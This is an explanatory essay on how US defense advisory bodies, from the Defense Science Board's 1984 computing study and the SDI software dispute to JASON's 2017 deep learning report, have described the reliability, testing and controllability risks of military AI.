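# How US defense science advisers have described the risks of AI, from the 1980s to 2026

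## The advisory bodies and how their reports can be compared

Defense science advisers are scientists, engineers and executives from outside the US government whom the Pentagon or Congress asks for advice on technical questions. They usually work part-time, in panels known as advisory bodies, and many hold security clearances. These bodies can make recommendations but cannot make policy, buy weapons or stop programs. Since the early 1980s, the Pentagon has repeatedly asked them what artificial intelligence can do for the armed forces and what could go wrong. The Pentagon is formally the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

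The technology called AI has changed a good deal since the 1980s. Military AI then mostly meant expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers wrote with the help of specialists. Today it mostly means machine learning, in which engineers fit a system to data instead of writing its rules. The advisers' worries have changed as well. Some reports are about whether very large programs can work at all, while others are about who decides to use force, how far operators should trust a machine, whether anyone can switch it off, or whether rivalry over AI makes war more likely. To judge any of these reports as evidence, a reader needs to know who wrote it, who set the question, and who decided whether to make it public.

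### Five bodies

The Defense Science Board was the Pentagon's standing panel from 1956 until January 2026. It had up to 40 members, most of them with technical expertise, and wrote in-depth studies of specific topics, according to the magazine Aerospace America. The Pentagon appointed the members and paid the costs. Under the *DSB Charter*, the board worked in response to specific tasks, so its members did not usually choose their own subjects. Some of its reports are public in full, others only as executive summaries, and a few not at all.

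The Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring in people from business. It had up to 20 members, who over the years included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Michael Bloomberg. The Pentagon paid for this board too, and under the board's *Charter* (2020), Pentagon officials approved each member for one to four years, with annual renewals. According to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, the Innovation Board met in public, while the Science Board met in private. The Innovation Board's best-known work on AI is a published list of ethical principles, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

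JASON, founded in 1960, is a group of about 70 scholars, most of them university scientists. Its members choose new members. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped sponsoring JASON after the group turned down candidates the agency had proposed, and another Pentagon office took over as sponsor. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, handles JASON's travel, security and contracts. The agency that commissions a study pays for it and largely controls its release, and many of the studies are secret.

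Of these bodies, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are the most independent of the Pentagon. They are a private nonprofit organization that Congress chartered in 1863. The military office that requests a defense study pays for it under a contract, but the Academies pick the committee, post the proposed names for public comment and send the draft to outside reviewers. Committee members are mainly academics, people from industry and retired officials. The Academies publish most of their reports in full, with exceptions for classified work.

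Congress created the fifth body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), as a temporary commission in the defense act for fiscal 2019 and funded it from the defense budget. Members of Congress named 12 of the 15 commissioners, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one. The commissioners came from technology companies, universities and government. They met in private until a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the open-meetings law applied to the commission. It published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. Schmidt chaired the commission and, for part of the same period, the Defense Innovation Board, so where the two bodies agree, their opinions are not wholly independent.

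### How a study comes about

The Pentagon formed its newest panel, the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, in 2026 from the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. The new board works under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as both earlier boards did, and has published its rules in some detail.

A study starts with terms of reference, the sponsor's written instruction that sets the question. Under the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Charter* (2026), assignments come from the secretary, the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Congress can also order a study by law. Sponsors probably influence a study most by setting its question, and they can do so without meaning to. If officials ask a panel how to field autonomous vehicles faster, the panel will mostly describe obstacles to fielding them. Its members may still raise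 a danger that nobody asked about, but that takes extra effort.

The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026) describes a process for choosing members that takes place almost entirely within the Pentagon. The under secretary for research and engineering asks the board's staff and senior career and political officials to suggest candidates. The designated federal officer, a Pentagon employee, narrows the list. The under secretary then reviews it in consultation with the secretary's White House liaison, lawyers check it, and the secretary or deputy secretary appoints the members. Members receive travel costs but no pay.

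The panel then gathers information, largely through briefings from program offices, laboratories, military commands and contractors. Outsiders often depend on the people who run a program to learn how it is going, because few others have the data. The designated federal officer approves every agenda, attends every meeting in full and can adjourn it.

A smaller task force or subcommittee, with its own terms of reference, usually drafts the report. The rules give the advisers some protection. A subcommittee may not give its findings directly to the Pentagon. It must bring them to the full board, which discusses them in an open meeting unless a legal exemption for secrecy applies. Members must use their own judgment and represent no particular point of view.

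The finished advice goes up through the under secretary, who may or may not act on it. Whether to publish it is a separate decision, and even unclassified reports can be withheld. Steven Aftergood, who tracked government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, gave an example in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019). The Department of Agriculture had paid JASON for a 2016 study of ways to evaluate crop production. The study was unclassified, but the department's lawyers refused to release it, saying it was part of the government's internal deliberations.

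Sponsors also control whether a panel continues to exist. The new board's charter lapses after two years unless the Pentagon renews it. In early 2021 Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory boards and ordered a review of all the boards. The Defense Science Board's list of its publications, *DSB Reports*, has no entry between January 2021 and October 2022.

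The sponsor of a National Academies study negotiates the question but has no say over the findings, and outside reviewers examine the report before its release. Congress wrote the NSCAI's question into law. Such rules, whether strict or loose, do not prove that an official distorted a particular finding. Proving that would require drafts or testimony, and neither is public for most of these studies.

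### The JASON contract dispute of 2019

JASON's members chose one another, but they worked through a contract that the Pentagon could end. MITRE held a five-year umbrella agreement under which agencies ordered studies. By Aftergood's account, the Pentagon began arranging a successor agreement in November 2018 and solicited bids. On March 28, 2019, three days before the old agreement expired, it canceled the solicitation. In its letter to MITRE, *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* (2019), the Department of Defense explained that it now needed only one study instead of several. It offered to pay for that study, but without the arrangement that had let other agencies commission their own.

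The public learned of this from a hearing on April 9, when Representative Jim Cooper asked the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear warheads, whether she knew about it. Mike Griffin, then under secretary for research and engineering, had sought to end the contract, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). His office refused to discuss the matter. His reasons are still unclear, and an official who explained the contract to Aftergood did not know them.

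The nuclear agency kept JASON going. It announced a short contract with MITRE to run until the end of January 2020, Defense News' *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save JASON advisory group* (2019) reported. The $5 million deal covered three studies, on cyber security, the detection of nuclear explosions at high altitude and the aging of plutonium, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 23*. On May 3, members of both parties and both chambers of Congress wrote to the Pentagon that the cancellation "could damage our national security", according to a passage published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

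Congress then made it harder for the Pentagon to end its arrangement with JASON. The defense act for fiscal 2020 required the department to keep such an arrangement, moved the contract to a different under secretary, and required 180 days' notice to Congress before any future termination. The U.S. Congress' *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019) records that lawmakers also expected the new contract to let other agencies order studies as before. In 2021 MITRE won a new agreement with a ceiling of about $47 million, Defense Daily reported.

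JASON survived, but its main funder changed. Robert Levinson, an analyst at Bloomberg Government, reported in *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* that the Pentagon supplied all the money under the contract from fiscal 2014 through 2018, and that the Energy Department, the nuclear agency's parent, became the main funder from 2019. Total spending, he wrote, held steady at about $6.6 million a year. The agency that pays for a study also picks its subject, so fewer JASON reports on AI after 2019 could reflect the change in funder as much as the scientists' views.

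The 2021 agreement was due to expire on August 27, 2026. In May 2026 the Pentagon asked research centers whether they wanted to manage JASON next, according to *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a listing in HigherGov's database of federal contracts. Another HigherGov entry, *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026), covers a one-year support order that runs until the end of February 2027.

### The merger of 2026

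On January 29, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth approved the merger of the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. The Department of War presented the merger as an end to "indecisive overlapping groups" that delay results (*War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board*, 2026). The old boards could have up to 60 members between them, and the new one can have 40. It had 33 by late May, according to *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members* (Edwards, 2026). Its first chair is Milan Nikolich, a senior staff member at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory who earlier oversaw research and technology at the Pentagon.

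The Science, Technology and Innovation Board has two permanent subcommittees of up to 15 members each. The one on Strategic Options looks for military concepts and courses of action that would secure US "operational dominance". The one on National Security Innovation advises on new technologies and on what the Pentagon can learn from commercial practice. Neither has a standing task on the risks of AI. The closest item in the board's *Current Efforts* is norms of behavior and escalation thresholds, one of many areas listed for the Strategic Options subcommittee. Congress ordered the board's first two full studies, which concern a missile test range on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and the best way to organize software work under the secretary. The board's tasks could include AI, and its home page lists generative AI among recent subjects, but the old boards did that work.

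When the Pentagon announced the merger, Defense One asked whether the new board would meet in public, as the Innovation Board had, and got no answer. The charter makes open meetings the default, but the first meeting, on May 12 to 14 in Huntsville, Alabama, was closed for all three days. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) says that secret and open material were too intertwined to discuss separately. That is plausible for a missile range, and a single meeting does not settle how the board will treat other subjects.

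Opinions differ on whether the merger matters. Stan Soloway, a defense consultant and former member of another Pentagon board, told Aerospace America that each panel had its own role and that much depends on how the new board combines them. Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee who sat on the Innovation Board, was less concerned because both boards "merely give advice". For the study of AI risk, the most important loss would be the long technical reports that the Science Board specialized in and the Innovation Board produced only occasionally. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to write the new board into law through the fiscal 2027 defense bill, but the bill stalled in mid-2026 after a failed vote, according to Aerospace America.

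### Comparing the reports

Reports that are forty years apart and answer different questions are hard to set side by side. What can be compared is their framing, meaning how each one describes a risk. Five questions bring it out:

- Hazard: what harm do the advisers fear?
- Cause: what do they think would bring it about?
- Responsibility: whose job is it to prevent the harm?
- Remedy: what do they want done?
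- Omission: what do they leave out?

Suppose an air-defense battery fires on a friendly aircraft and two panels investigate. One concludes that the software misread the radar signal, holds the contractor responsible and recommends more testing. The other finds that the crew had seconds to decide and trusted the machine too readily, so it holds the army's training command responsible and recommends new drills and clearer displays. Both panels fear the same harm, but they would assign blame and spend money differently. Both also omit the question of whether the battery should have been on its automatic setting at all.

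Reliability, human authority and controllability recur throughout the reports and are easy to confuse. Suppose a commander, acting under lawful orders, sends a drone to destroy a radar station. The drone has no radio link, because its designers wanted to prevent an enemy from jamming it. Ten minutes before impact a ceasefire begins, but nobody can call the drone back, and it recognizes the radar and hits it. The drone is reliable, because it dependably does what its specification requires under real conditions. The strike also has human authority, because a person entitled to order it did so. But the commander lacks controllability, which is the ability to predict, correct and stop a system, including when it does something nobody intended.

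A drone can also be controllable but unreliable, for example if it turns around on command but often mistakes buses for radar trucks. If a technician launches an accurate, recallable drone without orders, the drone is reliable and controllable, but its use is unauthorized.

Controllability and reliability overlap. If the contract had required a recall link, its absence would count as a reliability failure, and testers could have caught it. Some advisers therefore treat controllability as one more requirement to write down and test. But a specification can't cover the most worrying cases, which are the ones nobody thought of in advance.

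The main reports run from the 1984 Defense Science Board study of new computing to a restricted 2025 briefing on generative AI.

| Date | Body | Report | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Defense Science Board | Study of military uses of new-generation computing | Full report |
| January 2005 | Defense Science Board | *Patriot System Performance* (on an air-defense missile) | Executive summary |
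| July 2012 | Defense Science Board | *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* | Full report |
| June 2016 | Defense Science Board | *Autonomy* | Full report |
| January 2017 | JASON | Study of AI and artificial general intelligence | Full report |
| October 2019 | Defense Innovation Board | *AI Principles* | Full report |
| September 2020 | Defense Science Board | *Counter Autonomy* | Executive summary |
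| March 2021 | NSCAI | *Final Report* | Full report |
| 2022 | National Academies | *Human-AI Teaming* | Full report |
| February 2025 | Defense Science Board | Briefing on generative AI | Nothing |

### Restricted reports

The last column matters more for recent years than for earlier ones. The Defense Science Board's list of publications has ten studies for 2008, none of them restricted, although the board may have left some secret work off the list. The list has 24 from January 2020 on. The public can read a complete final product for five of them, though the board also wrote restricted versions for one of those. For another 18, the public can read only an executive summary. The remaining one, the generative AI briefing, has no public part.

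If a concern disappears from public reports, the advisers may have discussed it in restricted ones, judged it minor, or been given terms of reference that excluded it. Its omission is better evidence of neglect when the sponsor's question clearly covered the subject and other specialists were writing about it at the time.

The gaps also skew the record toward the bodies that worked more openly. The National Academies, the Innovation Board and, in its later period, the NSCAI did much of their work in public. The Defense Science Board and JASON did not, and their members often saw classified details of weapons programs. The concerns of the advisers who knew most about a given system may therefore be the hardest to find.

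## Reliability as a limit on software complexity

In the 1980s, defense science advisers worried more about whether anyone could make a large military AI program work than about what it might decide. The programs they had in mind would apply thousands of rules to millions of pieces of data and answer in seconds. No single person would understand an entire program, and for some uses nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war.

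### A study that DARPA requested

The concern appears in a mostly optimistic study, the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984). Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and president of Rockefeller University, chaired the task force. Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, had set it up in January 1983. In the terms of reference, he asked for a list of high-priority uses, an estimate of their military impact, and advice on how to introduce and fund the technology. He told members to assume that compact, powerful supercomputers would exist by the 1990s. He mentioned problems of buying, training and maintenance, but did not ask what would happen if the systems failed in use.

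DARPA had requested the study, according to the Defense Science Board minutes of the task force's fifth meeting. Members were told to consider the agency's programs but to make recommendations that stood on their own merit. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sponsored the study, and Commander Ronald Ohlander, a DARPA program manager, was the executive secretary. DARPA was already funding research on parallel processing, in which many processors work on one problem at once, and Ohlander co-wrote an appendix calling for more of it.

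DARPA had a stake in the answer. While the task force was working, the agency published its plan for Strategic Computing, a ten-year program to develop machine intelligence and prove it in three military projects: a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a planner for naval and air battles. DARPA had historically spent about a tenth of its budget on computer science, according to *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985). The task force called the choice of the three projects "absolutely right". It mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation computer project but had no instructions to study the rivalry with Japan.

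DARPA's role does not seem to have kept members from voicing doubts. The task force warned readers not to assume that anyone knew how to give a vehicle adequate vision, or a computer an adequate understanding of speech or of a changing battle. It wrote that computer scientists could solve only "primitive toy problems" in those areas. It also printed two letters from members who thought DARPA's plan oversold the technology.

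The Defense Science Board task force picked seven applications: simulating war for training, assessing and managing battles, electronic warfare, autonomous vehicles, ballistic missile defense, the pilot's assistant, and logistics. It expected expert systems to be at their core. Individual members wrote and signed most of the detailed appendices, each of which opens with a warning that the rest of the group might disagree. Lederberg explained that no member could agree with all of them. Members disagreed mainly about how soon the applications would work.

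Charles Herzfeld, Corwin Osborn and James Rosa expected that within ten years an autonomous land vehicle could scout a route at up to 60 kilometers an hour, recognizing roads, landmarks and obstacles as it went. They also described an aircraft that would loiter over a battlefield and attack valuable targets on its own, and an undersea vehicle that would travel alone for a week or more to lay mines. They argued mainly that such machines would spare soldiers and expensive crewed craft. They discussed sensors, navigation and weapons, but not what would happen if a vehicle picked the wrong target.

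Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, thought the land vehicle was the most doubtful of the proposals. He wrote that machine vision was so far from what the task required that nobody could lay out a credible path to it. Robert Everett, president of the MITRE Corporation, favored smarter unmanned aircraft but asked how engineers could build a tank with no crew if they could not yet build a successful one with a crew of two. Brooks added that in a year of study the Defense Science Board task force had found only two or three expert systems in real operational use.

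### "Well-founded anxiety"

In a short discussion of software tools, the Defense Science Board task force wrote that the growing complexity of systems, and the critical jobs people were giving them, had caused "well-founded anxiety over our ability to manage such complexity". Many programs were already too complex for any one person to understand. Much of the knowledge of how they worked existed only in their creators' heads, and some programmers had reason to keep it there because it made them indispensable. Many people could also alter the machine code that a computer runs, and a supervisor would struggle to notice a change, whether it was a mistake or sabotage.

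The task force wanted to use AI to address the problem. Expert systems would help programmers write and debug software. They would also translate machine code into a higher-level description that a person could check. If they could not interpret a block of code, they would flag it for close inspection. The task force thought this might be the most important use of expert systems, since every other use of computers depended on sound software.

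Such a tool could catch secret or careless changes. But a readable description shows only what a program does, and a person must still decide whether it should do that in a situation the designers never considered. The auditing tool would also be a large program that somebody had to check. Everett in effect objected in his letter, writing that the idea that AI might solve problems people did not understand was "both unreasonable and dangerous" for the time being. He preferred to simplify the task first. He said earlier attempts to build an all-purpose computer model of the world had failed because the models became too complex to build, verify, update or use.

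### From the laboratory to life or death

The task force compared a typical laboratory demonstration with a system on which lives would depend. The first two rows below show its figures, and the last row shows their ratios.

| | Items in database | Rules | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | 10,000 | 100 | 1 day |
| Life-or-death use | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 second |
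| Change | 1,000 times as many | 100 times as many | 86,400 times faster |

The Defense Science Board task force foresaw computers at least 10,000 times faster than those of 1984. On such a machine, the laboratory demonstration would still take 8.6 seconds with no added rules or data. If the work grew in step with the data, it would take nearly two and a half hours. If the program had to check every rule against every item, the work would be 100,000 times that of the demonstration and take ten days. Better methods can skip most of those checks, but the task force warned that developing them would be the slowest part of the job, slower than building faster hardware.

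The rules were also expensive to write. Engineers had to interview specialists and turn what they knew into rules by hand, which until recently had cost about $1,000 a rule. At that rate, 10,000 rules would cost $10 million, and the 100,000 that the task force thought some systems might need would cost $100 million. This could exceed all other hardware and software costs combined. The task force wrote that the job required "a full rational understanding of the human behavior whose emulation is sought".

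It was not even clear whom to interview about battle management. John Cushman, a retired Army general who wrote that appendix, observed that modern war on land, at sea and in the air had no real experts, because nobody had experience of it. He proposed to create experts by having commanders fight realistic simulated battles, and then to write rules based on what the successful ones did, so any mistake in the simulation could end up in the rules.

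Neither the table nor the $1,000 figure includes a separate cost for testing. Rules have to be tested together because rules that are each correct can still produce errors in combination. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, while 10,000 rules form almost 50 million, and some errors involve three or more rules. The number of combinations to check therefore grew much faster than the number of rules as systems moved from the laboratory to the field.

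### Missile defense and Parnas's resignation

Missile defense strained these limits more than any other application. In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", which led to a research program called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known to critics as Star Wars. Its computers would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, track them, assign weapons and determine whether each shot had succeeded.

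William Perry and Duane Adams, who wrote the Defense Science Board appendix on the subject, compared missile defense software to the Great Wall of China and warned that with existing tools it could take as long to build. Engineers would not be able to fully check the system once it was in place. It would have to respond within seconds, would get no second chance, and once enabled would have to work without human intervention (in 1987 Congress required a human decision to fire). Perry and Adams treated these as requirements to be met with better programming tools, a very good simulator and fault-tolerant computers. They thought the feasibility of missile defense would depend on beam weapons, sensors, enemy countermeasures, and the cost and reliability of so large a system, rather than on computer technology. They also thought the core task did not need AI, because conventional methods were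 faster and well enough understood.

Less than seven months after the report, David Parnas drew the opposite conclusion from much the same list. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported that Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria and a consultant to the Office of Naval Research, was one of nine scientists whom the SDI office had asked to advise it on battle management computing at $1,000 a day. He resigned on June 28, 1985. *SDI* (Parnas, 1988) described the panel's job as recommending research that would solve the computing problems of space-based defense, a wording that left little room to answer that research could not solve them.

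With his resignation Parnas submitted eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He wrote that he had no objection to weapons work in general, and he had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He began by arguing that software lacks the continuity of most other engineered products. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in input produces a small change in output, so an engineer who tests a bridge with a 10-ton truck and a 20-ton truck can trust it with a 15-ton truck. But a program that correctly tracks 10 missiles and 20 missiles can still fail at 16, if 16 happens to fill a block of memory exactly and the programmer mishandled that case. Computer hardware also has many possible states, but unlike most software, it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively.

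Parnas then named six features of the proposed system and drew a consequence from each:

1. Nobody could know the behavior of enemy missiles and decoys before the battle. Programmers must make assumptions about targets in order to write the software, and an enemy could make those assumptions false on the day.
2. An attacker would destroy or jam unpredictable parts of the network. Software can cope with lost parts if failures are rare, unrelated and familiar from experience, and if there is spare capacity and time. None of this would hold.
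3. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. No large software system had ever gone into service without such tests, and even small changes to aircraft software required test flights.
4. The war would be over too quickly for people to intervene or repair the program. Military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, for which the Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter.
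5. The computers would face strict deadlines without knowing how much work to expect. Engineers normally plan for the worst case, but here they could not say what it was.
6. The software would be larger than any before it, and would join many sensors and weapons whose own programs kept changing. Difficulty grows with size and with the number of connections.

He therefore believed that nobody could ever be confident the system would work. This is a weaker claim than that it would certainly fail, and much easier to support. A country that cannot tell whether its defense works must keep acting as if it had none, so nuclear weapons would remain a threat.

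Parnas did not expect automatic programming, mathematical proofs of correctness or AI to solve the reliability problem. In his essay on AI, he distinguished two meanings of the term. The first, using computers for problems that once required human intelligence, offers no particular method. The second is programming with rules of thumb taken from experts, the method the Lederberg task force relied on. Parnas argued that such rules turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Programmers add a rule whenever they find a case the existing ones miss, and end up with a program whose behavior is hard to predict. An AI system built this way would add to the reliability problem.

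### The Eastport reply

The rest of the panel, led by Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California, called itself the Eastport Study Group. In *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the group conceded that software of this size would contain errors, that nobody could test the whole defense except in a war, and that no breakthrough would make it possible to write ten million lines of error-free code. It did not expect expert systems or automatic programming to be enough either. It still concluded that the software was feasible with technology that engineers could develop within several years, if the Pentagon chose the right architecture, meaning the way the system was divided into parts.

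In the designs the Eastport Study Group had seen, contractors planned the sensors and weapons first and left the software for later. These designs relied on an earlier Pentagon study whose ideal was for every part of the system to have complete information about every target. The Study Group instead proposed dividing the satellites into small battle groups that would act largely on their own, as army units do. A battle group would not need information about events on the other side of the earth, and a failure in one would not spread to the others.

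Platforms that chose their targets independently would waste some ammunition, because two might shoot at the same missile. In a preliminary analysis with simulations, the panel found that they would need only about 20 percent more shots than perfectly coordinated platforms. The panel thought simpler software was well worth the extra shots.

The main benefit was in testing. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent of a large salvo to hit, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. The Eastport Study Group argued that engineers could likewise test each battle group separately and infer how the full system would perform.

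The proposal deals best with the problem of size, because smaller, separate programs with a common standard for exchanging messages are easier to write and replace than one enormous program. The proposal also makes losing parts of the network less serious, since a group that is cut off can keep fighting.

The reply is weaker on deadlines. The Eastport Study Group itself estimated that a weapon platform would cover only about 2.5 percent of the earth's surface. If all the missiles came from one place, about 2.5 percent of the orbiting weapons could shoot at them as they rose, and the few groups overhead would face the whole attack. The panel also warned that a complex computing system can work perfectly under a light load and fail under a heavy one. A test of a single group would therefore have to reproduce the load of a full war, and nobody could predict that load.

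Predicting full-scale performance from small tests also requires that the groups fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose there are 100 groups and each passes 95 percent of its tests. If their failures are unrelated, about 95 groups will work in an attack, and the number will almost never fall below 80. If all the failures come from one shared error that appears in 5 percent of attacks, the entire defense will fail in one attack out of 20. Tests of single groups would show the same 95 percent pass rate in both cases. The Eastport Study Group wanted different companies to build different groups so that they would not share errors. Yet it also called for research into whether programmers working separately tend to make the same mistakes, which would weaken the case for using several versions of a program as a safeguard. Some coordination between groups would still be needed, such as deciding which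 warheads to shoot first in mid-flight, and the panel admitted that engineers would have to rely on simulation to test it.

The reply is weakest on unknown targets. Every group would encounter an unfamiliar decoy at about the same moment, and all the companies would have written their software from much the same intelligence about Soviet missiles. The panel recommended competing simulators and "red teams" to invent attacks, but these would help only with attacks that someone on the American side had imagined. Smaller groups would give commanders more choice about which weapons to arm, but no time to fix a program during the battle.

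The two sides were also judging different systems. Parnas took literally Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. The Eastport Study Group did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect, but thought that a defense in the period 2000 to 2010 could be good enough to leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. Software that sometimes fails badly can create that uncertainty, because the attacker cannot count on the failure, but it cannot achieve Reagan's goal. Parnas had the better argument on that point. The panel's case for the more modest goal was reasonable but unproven. The panel had no working prototype, recommended building several, and acknowledged that no formula could predict whether a large software project would succeed.

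The SDI office accepted the report and agreed that battle management could be the hardest part of the program. Supporters outside the office took up the argument too. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* said that the critics wrongly assumed a single program in a central computer. This was a fair point about some critics, but most of Parnas's six features would also apply to a decentralized system.

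### Outside critics and the turn to management

The dispute soon spread beyond the advisory panels. In *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, Lin (1985) wrote in Scientific American that reliable software for missile defense might be impossible. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group critical of the military's growing dependence on computers, covered the argument in its newsletter. Jonathan Jacky reported there on a debate among four prominent computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the national press also covered. Jacky later wrote a chapter on Strategic Computing for a 1987 book, *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*, according to his own list of writings in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. The critics thus connected two programs that the Pentagon ran separately. DARPA was promising machine intelligence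 for the battlefield through Strategic Computing, and SDI needed software more dependable than anyone had yet produced.

In 1987 a Defense Science Board task force on military software, chaired by Brooks, concluded that the main problems were managerial, not technical. It wanted the Pentagon to change how it bought software by using commercial products where possible and developing the rest in stages with the people who would use it. It did not ask for a major new research program. Brooks had made a similar argument in his 1984 letter, urging the Defense Science Board task force to favor modest systems that the services could field early and improve with experience.

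The 1987 task force still feared software that fails when people need it, but traced the problem to rigid contracts and specifications written too early. This shifted responsibility from the scientists who judge what is possible to the officials who run programs. The change was probably an improvement for most military software. A logistics program that fails in its first month can be corrected in the second, and better management makes that more likely. But the task force's explanation left little room for Parnas's conclusion that the Pentagon should not attempt certain systems at all. Developing software in stages works because users discover the errors, and users could not test a missile defense under real conditions before a nuclear war.

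In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, published *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*. The agency judged that there was a significant probability of the system failing catastrophically in its first battle. It pointed out that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after long use and repeated correction. Nobody ever built the space-based defense that Reagan had proposed, so neither Parnas's argument nor the Eastport group's was tested.

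## Reliability as a matter of testing systems that learn

Both sides in the missile-defense dispute assumed that people would write the software. A program might be too long for one person to read, but people had written every rule in it, and a tester could compare each rule with a specification. With machine learning, engineers don't write the rules. To make software that finds tanks in aerial photographs, they collect thousands of pictures, label them, and run a procedure that adjusts millions of numbers, called parameters, until the program's answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like, so the labeled pictures are the closest thing to a full specification, and they cover only what somebody happened to photograph.

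A machine-learning model's behavior can also change over time. A conventional program does the same thing until a programmer edits it, but engineers retrain a model when they have new data, and some systems keep adjusting while in use. An update that makes a model better at finding tanks in snow may unintentionally make it slightly worse at finding them in sand.

### JASON and the "ilities"

In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked JASON to explain deep learning, the machine learning with many-layered neural networks behind most of the recent progress. Most of the office's specific questions were about general intelligence, and one was whether anyone could check intelligent systems well enough to be sure they would do what people wanted. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) called the methods for this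 "immature". The scientists had heard only unclassified briefings, largely from academics, and none about Pentagon systems in development, so their conclusions are about the technology, not any particular weapon.

"Ilities" is a nickname for the qualities that a product needs besides working in a demonstration. JASON's lists include reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability, evolvability, "debug-ability" and "attackability". The lists do not name explainability, although much of JASON's reasoning is about how hard it is to explain what a network does. The group judged deep learning weak on these qualities and called this a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems.

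JASON divided a deep learning system into the ordinary code that runs the network and the network's parameters. Programmers can write the code to professional standards. The parameters, which sometimes number in the billions, have values that depend on the training data, the order in which the network processes the data, and the training method. Two networks trained separately for the same job will have different parameters and will probably give different answers to unusual inputs. Nobody can find the reasons for a network's answers by reading its parameters, and JASON concluded that nobody can know how a network will respond to every possible input.

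The number of possible inputs is enormous. A color picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, and pictures of animals occupy a tiny, convoluted part of the space of all such pictures. JASON used an example from a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues, in which a network correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers calculated which change to the pixels would push the picture most directly toward the category "gibbon" and added a very faint version of that pattern. The new picture still looked like the same panda to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. JASON thought that networks of this size would always have such pockets of error. Testing a network on normal panda photographs, even a large collection of them, would probably not reveal them.

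JASON compared deep learning with the history of software, drawing on computer scientist Mary Shaw's 1990 account. Software began as a craft, became a commercial product made largely by trial and error, and only later turned, in some areas, into engineering with a science behind it. JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage and advised the Pentagon to support a discipline of AI engineering. The comparison suggests that deep learning will become engineering given time and money. But JASON also wrote that the nature of neural networks may make it intrinsically hard for them to reach that stage, and it did not choose between the two views.

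Its practical advice fits either view. It recommends that engineers use a network as one component of a larger system in which other software supervises it, that the Pentagon write error rates into its requirements, and that testers look for weaknesses outside the expected conditions. Developers usually measure accuracy on data set aside from the training collection, so the measure misleads if that collection does not resemble the real world. It can also hide which mistakes matter, since confusing two models of truck is much less serious than confusing a truck with an ambulance. Most models also need periodic retraining, which the Pentagon's purchasing process would have to allow for.

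JASON was less cautious about self-driving vehicles in its summary than in a later chapter. In the summary, it wrote that policy now limited them more than technology did. In the later chapter, it wrote that they were only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions, and that the military would need at least a decade of difficult work to get comparable vehicles. The later chapter fits the argument about the ilities much better.

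### Testing that continues after fielding

Seven months before JASON's report, the Defense Science Board had described the same problem while studying how the services could use autonomy more widely. The under secretary in charge of buying weapons had requested the study. The board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) called the Pentagon's testing methods "inadequate" for software that learns and adapts. Nobody could test such software exhaustively, and often there was no single right answer to test against, because the software might find a better one with experience.

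The Defense Science Board put much of the blame on the Pentagon's procedures, which separate developmental testing, where engineers check that a system meets its specification, from operational testing, where military users try it under realistic conditions. The board wanted one continuous process instead. Developers would release the core functions early, let users work with them, test each addition, keep the ability to return to an earlier version, and continue testing for as long as the system was in service. The board asked the Pentagon's offices for operational and developmental testing to work out the methods. It also said operators would have to stop expecting weapons that "just work" on delivery.

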